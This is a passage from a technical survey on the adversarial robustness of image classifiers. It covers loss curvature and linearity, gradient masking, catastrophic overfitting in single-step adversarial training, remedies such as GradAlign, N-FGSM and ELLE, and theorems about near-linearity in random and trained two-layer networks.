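Neither method is near the top today. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 robust models from the RobustBench ranking, all tested with AutoAttack. The leader on CIFAR-10 keeps 75.3% accuracy at 8/255, and the leader on ImageNet keeps 62.1% at 4/255. The averages are 53.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on ImageNet, close to the 52.8% and 47.0% that Qin and colleagues reported for LLR in 2019. These comparisons are rough because Qin and colleagues used a different attack and, on ImageNet, only a small part of the test set.

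The gap does not show that penalising non-linearity is a worse approach. The CIFAR-10 leader is a wide residual network with 94 layers, twice as wide as the 40-layer network that Qin and colleagues used. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the ranking also had extra training data. A fair comparison would train LLR at the same scale. The ranking is also somewhat dated, since its newest model is from 2024.

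### Linear but fragile

Linearity alone does not make a network robust. In the quadratic model, a loss with no curvature has an adversarial example at distance c/‖g‖. With c = 1 and a gradient of norm 10, that distance is 0.1, less than the 0.25 for the strongly curved loss with a gradient of norm 1. Srinivas and colleagues introduced normalised curvature partly so that they could train low-curvature networks with steep gradients, which are not robust, and study them separately from low-curvature networks with small gradients.

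A linear classifier is the simplest model that can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations even though its logits are exactly linear in the input. The softmax still makes its loss nonlinear along an attack that changes the answer on a confidently classified image.

Qin and colleagues turned this observation into a second bound. If p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation that treats the logits as linear, then

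|g·z| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p).

In the two-class case, let p be the predicted probability of the correct class. If a perturbation changes the margin between the logits by s, the first-order change in the loss has size (1 − p)|s| and the second-order remainder is ½p(1 − p)s². The square of the first-order change is 2(1 − p)/p times the remainder, so for p = 0.9 and a remainder of 0.01, the first-order change is only about 0.047.

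If e is small, a cross-entropy loss that is nearly linear around a correctly classified image must therefore be nearly flat there, whereas logits can be nearly linear and still steep. This difference resolves an apparent contradiction between two papers. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on the linearity of steep logits, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that making the loss more linear helps.

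### Gradient masking

A sharply curved loss can also make a fragile network look robust. In *gradient masking*, a network's gradients fail to guide attacks to nearby adversarial examples. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction rises from 0.1 to 1 within the first tenth of the budget, then falls back to 0.1 by the end of the budget. FGSM takes one full-length step, so it ends where the loss is no higher than at the start. An attack with smaller steps could stop near the peak, and another direction might raise the loss much further.

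*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that the loss of masked networks rose sharply close to the image and then fell very quickly, while the loss of an undefended network rose quickly and stayed high. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) plotted the loss of adversarially trained networks on ImageNet and MNIST along two directions, the sign of the network's own gradient and an adversarial direction taken from another network. The plots showed sharp curvature close to the images, which made single-step attacks produce harmless perturbations.

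Single-step training can create this curvature. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), early in such training FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD, but later it raises it much less. Two steps may not be enough either. A network that Qin and colleagues trained on two-step PGD examples classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but none under a strong attack.

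Any claim about linearity and robustness has to account for masking, because the remainder can have either sign. A positive remainder makes the network more vulnerable, while a negative one can cause a weak attack to miss a vulnerability. LLR penalises the size of the remainder regardless of sign, so it counters both effects.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked their wide residual network for gradient masking in two ways. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from changes in the loss instead of computing them directly. If the network's gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have found more adversarial examples than PGD, but it left the accuracy higher, at 44.5%. Qin and colleagues later measured 37.6% for a published CURE network under their strongest attack, so the earlier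 figures were somewhat too high, but most of the robustness was real.

### What the interventions establish

γ and the Hessian's eigenvalues fall during adversarial training, but this is only a correlation. Lower curvature could be a by-product of whatever makes the network robust. CURE and LLR are better evidence that lower curvature itself improves robustness, because they penalise non-linearity without training on high-loss examples.

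The most informative experiments set μ to zero in LLR, leaving γ as the only penalty. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer network trained this way had 49.4% accuracy under the strongest attack, versus 51.1% for the full method. With two search steps, the γ penalty gave 44.5% accuracy, while adversarial training gave 0%. With one step, the γ penalty gave only 1.6%, so the search still has to be good enough to find large remainders.

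The experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that reduced curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks. CURE penalises absolute curvature, which a network can lower by shrinking all its gradients, and the bound above shows that a small γ also limits the first-order change. Both penalties can therefore work partly through smaller gradients. On ImageNet, adding the explicit gradient term to LLR raised accuracy under attack from 41.3% to 47.0%, which suggests that gradient size matters in its own right.

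Roth and colleagues penalised the size of the Jacobian and obtained a network that was both robust and more linear. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports nearly state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet from penalising only the norm of the loss gradient at clean images. Roth and colleagues had argued that such a penalty should not protect well against iterated attacks, because a single gradient poorly approximates the Jacobian's top singular vector.

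The newer result depended critically on smooth activation functions, probably because, unlike ReLU, they make the gradient at the image reflect which units are close to their thresholds.

These experiments show that penalising either non-linearity or gradient size can make a network robust. Separating their effects would require training networks with the same gradient norm but different curvature, checking them for gradient masking, and comparing their accuracy under a strong attack. Normalised curvature would be suitable to vary.

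### Lower curvature without a penalty

The choice of activation function also affects curvature. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, replacing ReLU with softplus in the 40-layer network raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 46.9% to 49.8% for adversarial training, but lowered it from 50.8% to 50.5% for TRADES. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* found that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images falls as training continues. *RCR-AF* (2025) reports that a new smooth activation gave better accuracy under AutoAttack than ReLU and the smooth activations GELU and Swish.

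Moderate curvature can make a network more robust than the lowest curvature does. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) used adversarial training on networks whose activations had an adjustable maximum second derivative. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this value was between 4 and 10, and it fell on either side. The pattern was the same for two architectures, three training methods, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although they trained only one network per setting. They think activations with too little curvature limit what the network can represent.

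They explain the decline above 10 in terms of the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, but they did not measure its curvature with respect to the input. The two curvatures can differ, and the activation function alone does not determine the input curvature. For example, doubling the weights into a softplus unit and halving the weights out of it has the same effect as doubling the unit's largest second derivative.

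The learning rate may also matter. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that stochastic gradient descent with a larger constant learning rate lowers input curvature, even without any attack or penalty during training. The argument assumes that training is close to convergence, and it may fail for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

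## When single-step training destroys linearity

In adversarial training on FGSM examples, the network usually becomes more robust from epoch to epoch at first, but then its accuracy under PGD can fall to almost zero, often within a single epoch. Its accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time, so anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would think that training was going well. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this failure in 2020 and named it *catastrophic overfitting*. It differs from robust overfitting, a slow decline in robustness on test images, because the network also loses its robustness on training images.

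PGD can beat FGSM by a wide margin only if the loss is strongly non-linear around the images, so the collapse implies some loss of linearity almost by definition. Researchers have to measure whether linearity also disappears along random directions and test whether preserving it prevents the collapse.

### The collapse at epoch 23

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and tracked its linearity on test images. They measured linearity by *gradient alignment*, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image x and the gradient at x + η, averaged over images and over noise η drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε for each input value. Gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. The collapse came around epoch 23.

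| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single gradient was enough to find nearly the worst perturbation. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell along with the alignment.

For two gradients of equal length, an alignment of 0.95 corresponds to a relative gradient change of 32%, and an alignment of 0.05 to 138%. The gradient therefore became unstable even under random perturbations little more than half as long as FGSM's. This instability could not have been inferred from accuracy alone.

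Low gradient alignment does not prove that the loss is non-linear along random directions, because the gradient can change without causing an error in the output. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss directly, using the interpolation error that its method, ELLE, penalises. This error jumped when the collapse occurred during FGSM training at 8/255, but stayed low during PGD training.

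### A single filter can cause it

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found catastrophic overfitting at ε = 10/255 even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four 3-by-3 filters. PGD accuracy and gradient alignment dropped together around epoch 6. The network learned an edge detector resembling a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours.

A simple Laplace filter for one colour channel multiplies the central pixel by 4 and its four nearest neighbours by −1. In a patch of uniform brightness these terms cancel, so a unit with a bias of −0.01 has an input of −0.01 and is off. Uniform noise of up to 10/255 per pixel shifts this input by about 0.1 (one standard deviation), which turns the unit on nearly half of the time. A filter with nine equal weights and the same Euclidean norm gives about 6.7 at a brightness of 0.5. The same noise also shifts its input by about 0.1,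 which is far too little to switch the unit off.

For a network with a single filter, the effect on alignment has a simple formula. If all the output weights have the same size, alignment is

n_both / √(n_clean · n_noisy),

where n_clean and n_noisy are the numbers of units that are on at the clean and the noisy image, and n_both is the number that are on at both. Suppose 10 of 1,000 units are on at the clean image, and noise turns on another 490. The alignment is then 10/√(10 × 500), or 0.14. If 480 units are on at the clean image and 500 at the noisy one, with 470 in common, it is 0.96.

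In the trained network, the Laplace-like filter and the weights that carry its output grew much larger after the collapse, so the filter dominated the gradient. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

### Why training begins with aligned gradients

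FGSM training succeeds at first because networks start out with fairly stable gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved this for a network with one convolutional layer, random normally distributed weights and no biases. As the numbers of filters and image patches grow, the alignment at initialisation is at least

max{1 − √2 · (E[exp(−(ŵ·z)²/ε²)])^½, 0.5},

where z is an image patch with uniformly random pixels, ŵ is a filter scaled to length 1, and E is the average over both.

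The 0.5 comes from the probability that a unit on at the clean image stays on under noise, with larger filters counting for more. Only this probability remains because the output weights are random with mean zero, so the terms that involve two different filters average out. Noise is as likely to raise a pre-activation as to lower it, so the probability is at least one half, however strong the noise. The other part of the bound approaches 1 when ŵ·z is usually much larger than ε. For ε up to 0.1, about three times the usual budget, the computed alignments and both lower bounds lay between 0.7 and 1.

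A real ResNet-18 also started high, at 0.85. But the lemma covers only random weights, and training can produce filters that random initialisation almost never would. The lemma does not predict when this happens.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned the measure into a penalty. *GradAlign* adds

λ(1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x+η)))

to the FGSM training loss, where λ sets the strength. It needs no search for the worst point, unlike LLR, but it makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. The penalty itself contains input gradients, so updating the weights means differentiating through a gradient computation, which is known as double backpropagation.

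The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs without early stopping. For each network, the perturbation budget was the same in training and testing. The test attack was 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training method | Clean, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | PGD, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
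| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets and at 32/255, though clean accuracy at 32/255 was too low for the network to be useful. At 16/255, the accuracy of two-step PGD had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, and adding GradAlign raised its average to 29.8%. Under AutoAttack, the networks trained with FGSM and GradAlign kept 44.5% accuracy at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255, so gradient masking does not explain most of their robustness.

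GradAlign provides cleaner evidence about linearity than CURE or LLR, because a network cannot lower the GradAlign penalty by shrinking its gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it with CURE and a gradient-norm penalty, which both depend on gradient size, combining each of the three with FGSM training. At 8/255, all three prevented the collapse and gave similar robustness. At 16/255, accuracy with the gradient-norm penalty averaged only 13.6% and varied widely between runs, while CURE gave 25.4% and GradAlign 28.9%. A stable gradient direction thus matters for FGSM training apart from gradient size. The experiment does not show that linearity alone makes a network robust, since the networks were also trained on FGSM examples to reduce their loss under attack.

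On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and GradAlign made little difference. Gradient alignment declined gradually, as it does in PGD training.

### Shorter steps or stronger noise

Before GradAlign, the usual remedy was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget, take one step of size α, and clip the result to the budget. Wong, Rice and Kolter thought this helped because it made the training examples more diverse, whereas plain FGSM always moves every pixel by exactly ε.

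To test this explanation, Andriushchenko and Flammarion restricted ten-step PGD to perturbations that also move every pixel by exactly ε. The resulting networks were as robust as with ordinary PGD training (50.6% against 50.5%), so diversity is not essential. Their own explanation is the perturbation's shorter ℓ2 length, whose root-mean-square value is

√d · √(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3),

where d is the number of inputs. For the recommended α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε√d, which at a budget of 8/255 corresponds to a plain FGSM step of about 7/255.

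If length is the deciding factor, plain FGSM with this smaller step should work as well as the random start. With early stopping, it gave 45.4% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step. However, the random start only raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and accuracy was again 0% at 10/255.

One of their own ImageNet results does not fit. At 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after about three epochs, while plain FGSM training, which uses longer perturbations, kept 20.6% accuracy under PGD. They did not repeat this compute-intensive experiment with other random seeds.

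*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence that length is not the whole explanation. Its method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε per pixel, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and does not clip the result. If the noise and the gradient signs are unrelated, the total perturbation has a typical length of 1.53ε√d, which is about 2.7 for a small colour image at ε = 8/255, compared with 1.74 for plain FGSM. Even the step from the noisy image, where N-FGSM computes the gradient, is as long as a plain FGSM step.

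N-FGSM nevertheless avoided the collapse in their main tests. It matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with a third of the computation, and plots of the loss after training showed an undistorted surface similar to GradAlign's. De Jorge and colleagues concluded that strong noise implicitly regularises the loss. This would fit the single-layer network, because a filter that mainly amplifies noise is of little use for classifying very noisy images. Strong noise seems to change the loss surface itself, unlike shortening the perturbation, which makes a given surface closer to linear over the distance the attack covers.

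Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that N-FGSM also collapsed at large perturbation budgets or when training lasted longer. They call this *delayed* catastrophic overfitting and warn that a method can seem safe only because nobody has trained with it for long enough.

### Cheaper penalties

ELLE's interpolation error is closely related to curvature. For two random points a and b and a third point c = (1−t)a + tb, the error in a smooth loss is approximately

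−½t(1−t)(a−b)ᵀH(a−b),

where H is the Hessian at c. ELLE therefore penalises curvature along random directions. Such a penalty would hardly notice one strongly curved direction among 3,072, but the collapse also makes the loss non-linear along random directions, where ELLE can detect it.

ELLE took less than half the training time of GradAlign, CURE or LLR. An adaptive version, which switches to full strength only when the error is unusually large for the run so far, had 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 44.7% for GradAlign and 47.0% for ten-step PGD. At 16/255, both versions of ELLE reached about 18%, close to GradAlign's 17.5% but well below PGD's 24.8%.

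Longer runs gave less favourable results. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) benchmarks about 20 fast methods over 100 epochs of training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GradAlign kept 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM kept 47.8%. ELLE averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. A penalty on non-linearity can evidently be too weak, or sample too few directions, to keep the loss linear throughout training.

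The strongest published fast methods in the comparison reached about 50%, similar to PGD training with averaged weights. One of them, NuAT, penalises differences between the logits at clean and perturbed images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that this penalty pushes the network towards being locally constant, a special case of being locally linear. But NuAT fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where GradAlign kept 25.4%.

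### Cause or symptom

*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) attributes the collapse to local non-linearity. GradAlign prevented the collapse by keeping gradients aligned, which supports a causal role. But experiments with a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggest that high local linearity may be sufficient but not necessary to prevent the collapse. Neither result explains why a network would become non-linear.

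Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause of the collapse in the data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, that raised or lowered each pixel by β. At budgets ε of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training collapsed on the modified images when β was close to ε, but did not collapse on the original images.

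Much weaker patterns had no effect because the network did not use them. Much stronger patterns let the network classify robustly from the pattern alone. Patterns of intermediate strength were easy to learn but not robust enough, so a robust network had to combine them with the ordinary content of the image.

With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the collapse came around epoch 8. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but surged under FGSM, ending about 100 times as high. After the collapse, the FGSM-trained network relied only on the patterns.

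A control experiment removed from the images every component that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two. Curvature stayed low under both kinds of training, and no setting led to a collapse.

They infer that the network first becomes more non-linear because it needs to combine features. PGD still finds high-loss points on the curved surface, so training with it limits the curvature. FGSM increasingly misses these points. Once it does, the training loss no longer rewards robustness, and the network returns to the easy features. On this account, the loss of linearity results from what the network is learning and also causes the attack to fail, which allows linearity to decline further.

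The curvature changed in the same way on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although it is less certain that the same kind of feature is the cause there. Filtering fine detail out of the images raised the PGD accuracy of FGSM-trained networks from 0% to 47.0%. This is consistent with the noise-sensitive Laplace filter, but the same filtering did not help at 16/255.

Linearity also breaks down before the collapse, which supports a causal role. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the FGSM perturbation starts to lower the loss on a few "abnormal" training examples instead of raising it. A single step along the sign of the gradient can lower the loss only if a negative remainder outweighs the first-order rise. Pan evaluated networks every 50 batches during plain FGSM training and found that the cosine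 between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. Measurements taken once per epoch miss this earlier decline.

Pan traces the collapse to the weights. He drew a straight line from a running average of the weights to the weights after the collapse. Along this line, the FGSM training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan reset the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images dropped by more than eight points. This prevented the collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs of a method that otherwise collapsed in half of them. It did not prevent the collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average also drifts.

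Other explanations concern what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a hidden trigger. Both explanations are compatible with non-linearity being a cause. If the loss had stayed linear, the FGSM examples would have been as damaging as the PGD ones, and training on them would have kept penalising the network for its errors.

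## What has been proved about near-linearity

Networks with random weights are nearly linear over distances long enough to reach an adversarial example, and several theorems show that a single gradient step can change their answer. Only partial results exist for trained networks. The main one covers smooth two-layer networks and perturbations at right angles to the training data, directions in which the weights keep their random starting values. A separate theorem concerns the decision boundary rather than the network's output. If the boundary is flat enough, a random perturbation must be about √d times as long as an adversarial one to change the answer, where d is the input dimension.

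### Three scales

The theorems describe what happens as the input dimension d grows, so a perturbation counts as long or short relative to √d. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) considers an input of length √d, whose entries typically have size 1, and distinguishes three scales of perturbation. At the *macroscopic* scale, the perturbation is about as long as the input, and the output can vary in complicated ways. At the *mesoscopic* scale, its length grows more slowly than √d. Random networks have adversarial examples at this scale, at a roughly constant distance from the input as d grows. At the *microscopic* scale, the length shrinks towards zero. This scale matters only for ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

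Melamed and colleagues use the same names slightly differently. Their microscopic scale is the distance over which no ReLU switches, so the network is exactly linear, and their mesoscopic scale is the typical distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The adversarial examples in the theorems are at a distance of around 1 or more, which is much larger than a linear region. In a random network with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 hidden ReLUs, about 18 ReLUs switch per unit of length along a random direction, so the first one typically switches after about 0.06. A step of length 1 therefore leaves the starting region, and the network stays nearly linear over that step only if the many small changes in slope remain small in total.

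A small colour image with 3,072 values whose root mean square is 0.5 has length 28, about half the theorems' scale of √3,072. Doubling all lengths brings the image to that scale, where a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel has a length of about 3.5.

### One gradient step on a random network

Bubeck and colleagues study the function

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x))/√k,

where k is the number of hidden units and ψ is the activation function. A coin toss sets each output weight aᵢ to 1 or −1. The entries of each wᵢ are independent normal numbers with variance 1/d, which gives wᵢ a length of about 1. The sign of f(x) is the network's answer.

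For smooth activations, the proof uses three facts that hold with high probability. The output f(x) is at most a constant, because its terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The gradient's length is at least a constant. The curvature in any direction is at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The bound on the curvature comes from the formula for the second derivative in a direction u of length 1:

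uᵀHu = (a₁(w₁·u)²ψ″(w₁·x) + … + aₖ(wₖ·u)²ψ″(wₖ·x))/√k.

For a fixed direction u, each (wᵢ·u)² is about 1/d. Because the signs are random, the sum grows only as √k, and dividing by √k cancels that growth, so the curvature is typically about 1/d. To cover the worst direction, the proof bounds the curvature on a grid of directions at once. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, which raises the bound from 1/d to about 1/√d.

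The gradient can therefore change by at most about r/√d over a distance r, which is negligible if r is much smaller than √d. Suppose f(x) is 2, the gradient has length 1 and the curvature is at most 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A step of length 2.1 against the gradient lowers the linear approximation to −0.1. The approximation's error is at most ½ × 2.1² × 0.018, or 0.04, so a step less than 4% of the input's length makes the true output negative too.

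By the theorem, for any failure probability δ, one gradient step flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 1 − δ, and the step's length is at most a constant times √log(1/δ). The number of inputs d must exceed a constant times log(k/δ)·log(1/δ), so the width k may grow almost exponentially with d.

ReLU has no usable second derivative, so for ReLU networks Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient directly. They show that a perturbation of length R switches any given unit on or off with probability at most about R√(2 log(d)/d), which goes to zero at the mesoscopic scale. They also point out that the attack could use the sum of all aᵢwᵢ instead of the gradient. This direction does not depend on the input, so it works for different inputs. It works because a ReLU passes on half of its input on average, which gives the network a common linear part.

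The ReLU theorem requires the width to lie between roughly log⁶(d) and exp(d^0.24), with several unspecified constants. If these constants were all 1, the theorem would require at least 600,000 hidden units and at most 36 for a 90% success rate with 3,072 inputs, so no width would qualify. In experiments, however, the attack worked on far smaller networks. With one hidden layer, a step along the gradient flipped the sign for every sampled input once d and k exceeded 50. The same happened with up to six hidden layers at somewhat larger sizes. The experiments did not measure the remainder.

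### Other random networks

For deeper networks, three related papers find adversarial perturbations whose length, relative to the input, shrinks roughly as 1/√d. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first such result. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) later relaxed its conditions.

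| Paper | Random networks covered | What the proof establishes near the input |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, each layer much narrower than the one before | The gradient stays long but may turn |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, width less than exponential in d | The gradient hardly changes in any direction |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, similar widths on a logarithmic scale | The gradient hardly changes in any direction |
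| Montanari and Wu | Fixed depth, any width that grows with d, almost any activation | The output is nearly linear along the gradient |

#### A gradient that stays long

Daniely and Schacham show that when random weight matrices greatly reduce the dimension, the gradient stays large throughout a ball around the input, even as some units switch on or off. An attack that follows the gradient in very small steps then lowers the output at a steady rate until its sign changes. This argument does not require near-linearity, because the gradient may change direction a great deal along the way. The success of an iterated attack is therefore not evidence of linearity.

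They also ran a small test on networks with 2 to 8 layers, trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. The images were scaled to length √784 = 28. For most of the 1,000 images tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. This distance is of the order of magnitude the theorem predicts, although the theorem doesn't cover these networks because their hidden layers have equal width.

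#### Narrow layers and depth

Bartlett and colleagues split the change in the gradient between two nearby inputs into one term per layer. Each term depends on how many of the layer's units switch, how strongly the earlier layers amplify the perturbation, and how strongly the later layers amplify the result.

The narrowest layer matters because the proof must hold for all nearby inputs at once. It uses a grid of points whose number grows exponentially with the dimension. A layer with only 100 units maps the whole neighbourhood into 100 dimensions, so the layers after it need a much smaller grid. But narrow layers also reduce the distance over which the proof guarantees near-linearity. That distance grows with the square root of the smallest width, counting the input as a layer, rather than simply with √d.

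The guarantee again applies only to networks far larger than practical ones. The proof requires the smallest width to exceed a power of log(d_max), where d_max is the largest width. That power is 240 even for a single hidden layer. With 3,072 inputs, the smallest width would have to exceed 10²⁰⁰, ignoring an unspecified constant.

Depth has to stay fixed because very deep random ReLU networks can be almost constant. Each layer pulls different inputs closer together in direction. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the cosine after one wide layer is on average

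sin(θ)/π + (1 − θ/π)cos(θ).

The cosine between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Bartlett and colleagues prove that with at least d³ layers of suitable width, the outputs for any two inputs of length 1 differ by only a small fraction, with probability at least 90%. The network then gives the same answer for every input, so it has no adversarial examples.

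Montanari and Wu note that this is a special case, because a useful classifier has to output both labels. They expect deep random networks that output both labels to have adversarial examples, but expect these to be harder to find in one step because the function becomes rougher with depth.

#### Linear in one direction

For an attack to succeed in a single step, the output only has to be nearly linear along that step. Montanari and Wu prove this weaker property, which lets them drop the upper limit on width and allow activations that are not smooth. The proof is difficult because the gradient and the function it is used to predict depend on the same random weights.

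The proof depends on exactly how much information about the weights the gradient contains. In a two-layer network with first-layer weight matrix W, the slopes of the units at x depend on W only through the pre-activations Wx. The part of W that acts on directions at right angles to x is independent of Wx, so the proof can treat it as a fresh random draw. This gives the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step, and shows that the remainder goes to zero as d and the width grow.

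For activations with bounded slope, they also give an explicit lower bound on the success probability. The bound is 1 minus several terms, one of which is proportional to d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4), where d is the number of inputs and m is the width. With 3,072 inputs and 3,072 units, this term alone limits the guaranteed success rate to 46%, even if the unspecified constant in front is 1 and the activation is no steeper than ReLU.

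### What training can change

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. The theorems on random networks rely on the weights pointing in unrelated directions, which makes their contributions to the curvature cancel, and training can remove this cancellation.

In the two-layer network above, with 3,072 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and, for simplicity, ψ″ = 1, the largest curvature is about 0.018 while the weights are random. If training turns 31 of the units, or 1%, towards the same direction u and gives them output weights of the same sign, together they contribute 31/√3,072, or 0.56, to the curvature along u, about 31 times the earlier maximum. If this curvature stays constant, a perturbation of length 3.5 along u changes the gradient, whose length is about 1, by almost 2. A small group of aligned units can therefore make the network far from linear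 in one direction while it stays nearly linear in most others.

This matches what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in a trained ResNet-18, where only a few eigenvalues were large and the gradient pointed partly along the eigenvector with the largest one. If that network had been as close to linear as random networks provably are, PGD would not have beaten FGSM by such a wide margin. The random-network theorems therefore describe networks well at the start of training but poorly after standard training.

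The results for random networks show that a network can have adversarial examples before it has learned anything from data, so adversarial examples do not require overfitting or any particular property of the training images. But a random network's answers are meaningless, and a different mechanism could be responsible for adversarial examples once training has replaced most of the network's weights.

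### Trained networks and data on a subspace

Melamed and colleagues extended the theory to networks trained by gradient descent. Their main assumption about the data is that all training inputs lie in a linear subspace P with ℓ dimensions, where ℓ is smaller than d. For example, if the same 300 pixels were black in every small colour training image, 900 of the 3,072 input values would always be zero, and the images would lie in a subspace with 2,172 dimensions.

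Their network has two layers, with m hidden units and random initial weights, and gradient descent trains only the first layer. The gradient of the training loss with respect to a unit's weights is always a combination of training inputs, so every update lies in P and the part of the weights at right angles to P never changes. In the example, the weights attached to the black pixels would keep their random starting values.

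These leftover weights do nothing on the training data, but they respond as soon as a perturbation leaves the subspace. They are still random, so the argument for random networks applies to them. Melamed and colleagues prove two bounds, each with probability above 1 − δ. For an input x in P and any perturbation of length up to R at right angles to P, the off-subspace part of the gradient changes by at most

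20LR(√(log(m/δ)/(d − ℓ)) + log(1/δ)/m),

where L limits how fast the activation's slope can change. The off-subspace part of the gradient at x has a length of at least

β√(1 − 2√(log(1/δ)/d)),

where β is the smallest slope of the activation.

The first bound goes to zero relative to the second if R grows more slowly than √(d − ℓ), the unused dimensions make up a fixed share of d, and m grows at least in proportion to the number of unused dimensions. The network is then nearly linear at the mesoscopic scale, but only for movements off the subspace and only in the corresponding part of the gradient. Under the theorem, the network could still be strongly curved along the directions in which the training images differ.

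*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that, for the same kind of data, the off-subspace directions contain adversarial examples. The linear explanation is close to correct in this setting, but it leaves out that the vulnerable directions come from weights that did not need to change to fit the training data.

#### How much the assumptions exclude

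The activation must be smooth and its slope must never fall below β. This excludes ReLU but allows a smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. Melamed and colleagues explain that they need both conditions because they make no further assumptions about the data. They have no way to bound the number of ordinary ReLUs that would switch, because it depends on the training data and on the weights fitted to that data. If the slope could reach zero, all units might be nearly flat at a training image and the gradient could vanish. They suggest that weaker conditions would suffice if the data were random or the network had far more units than training examples.

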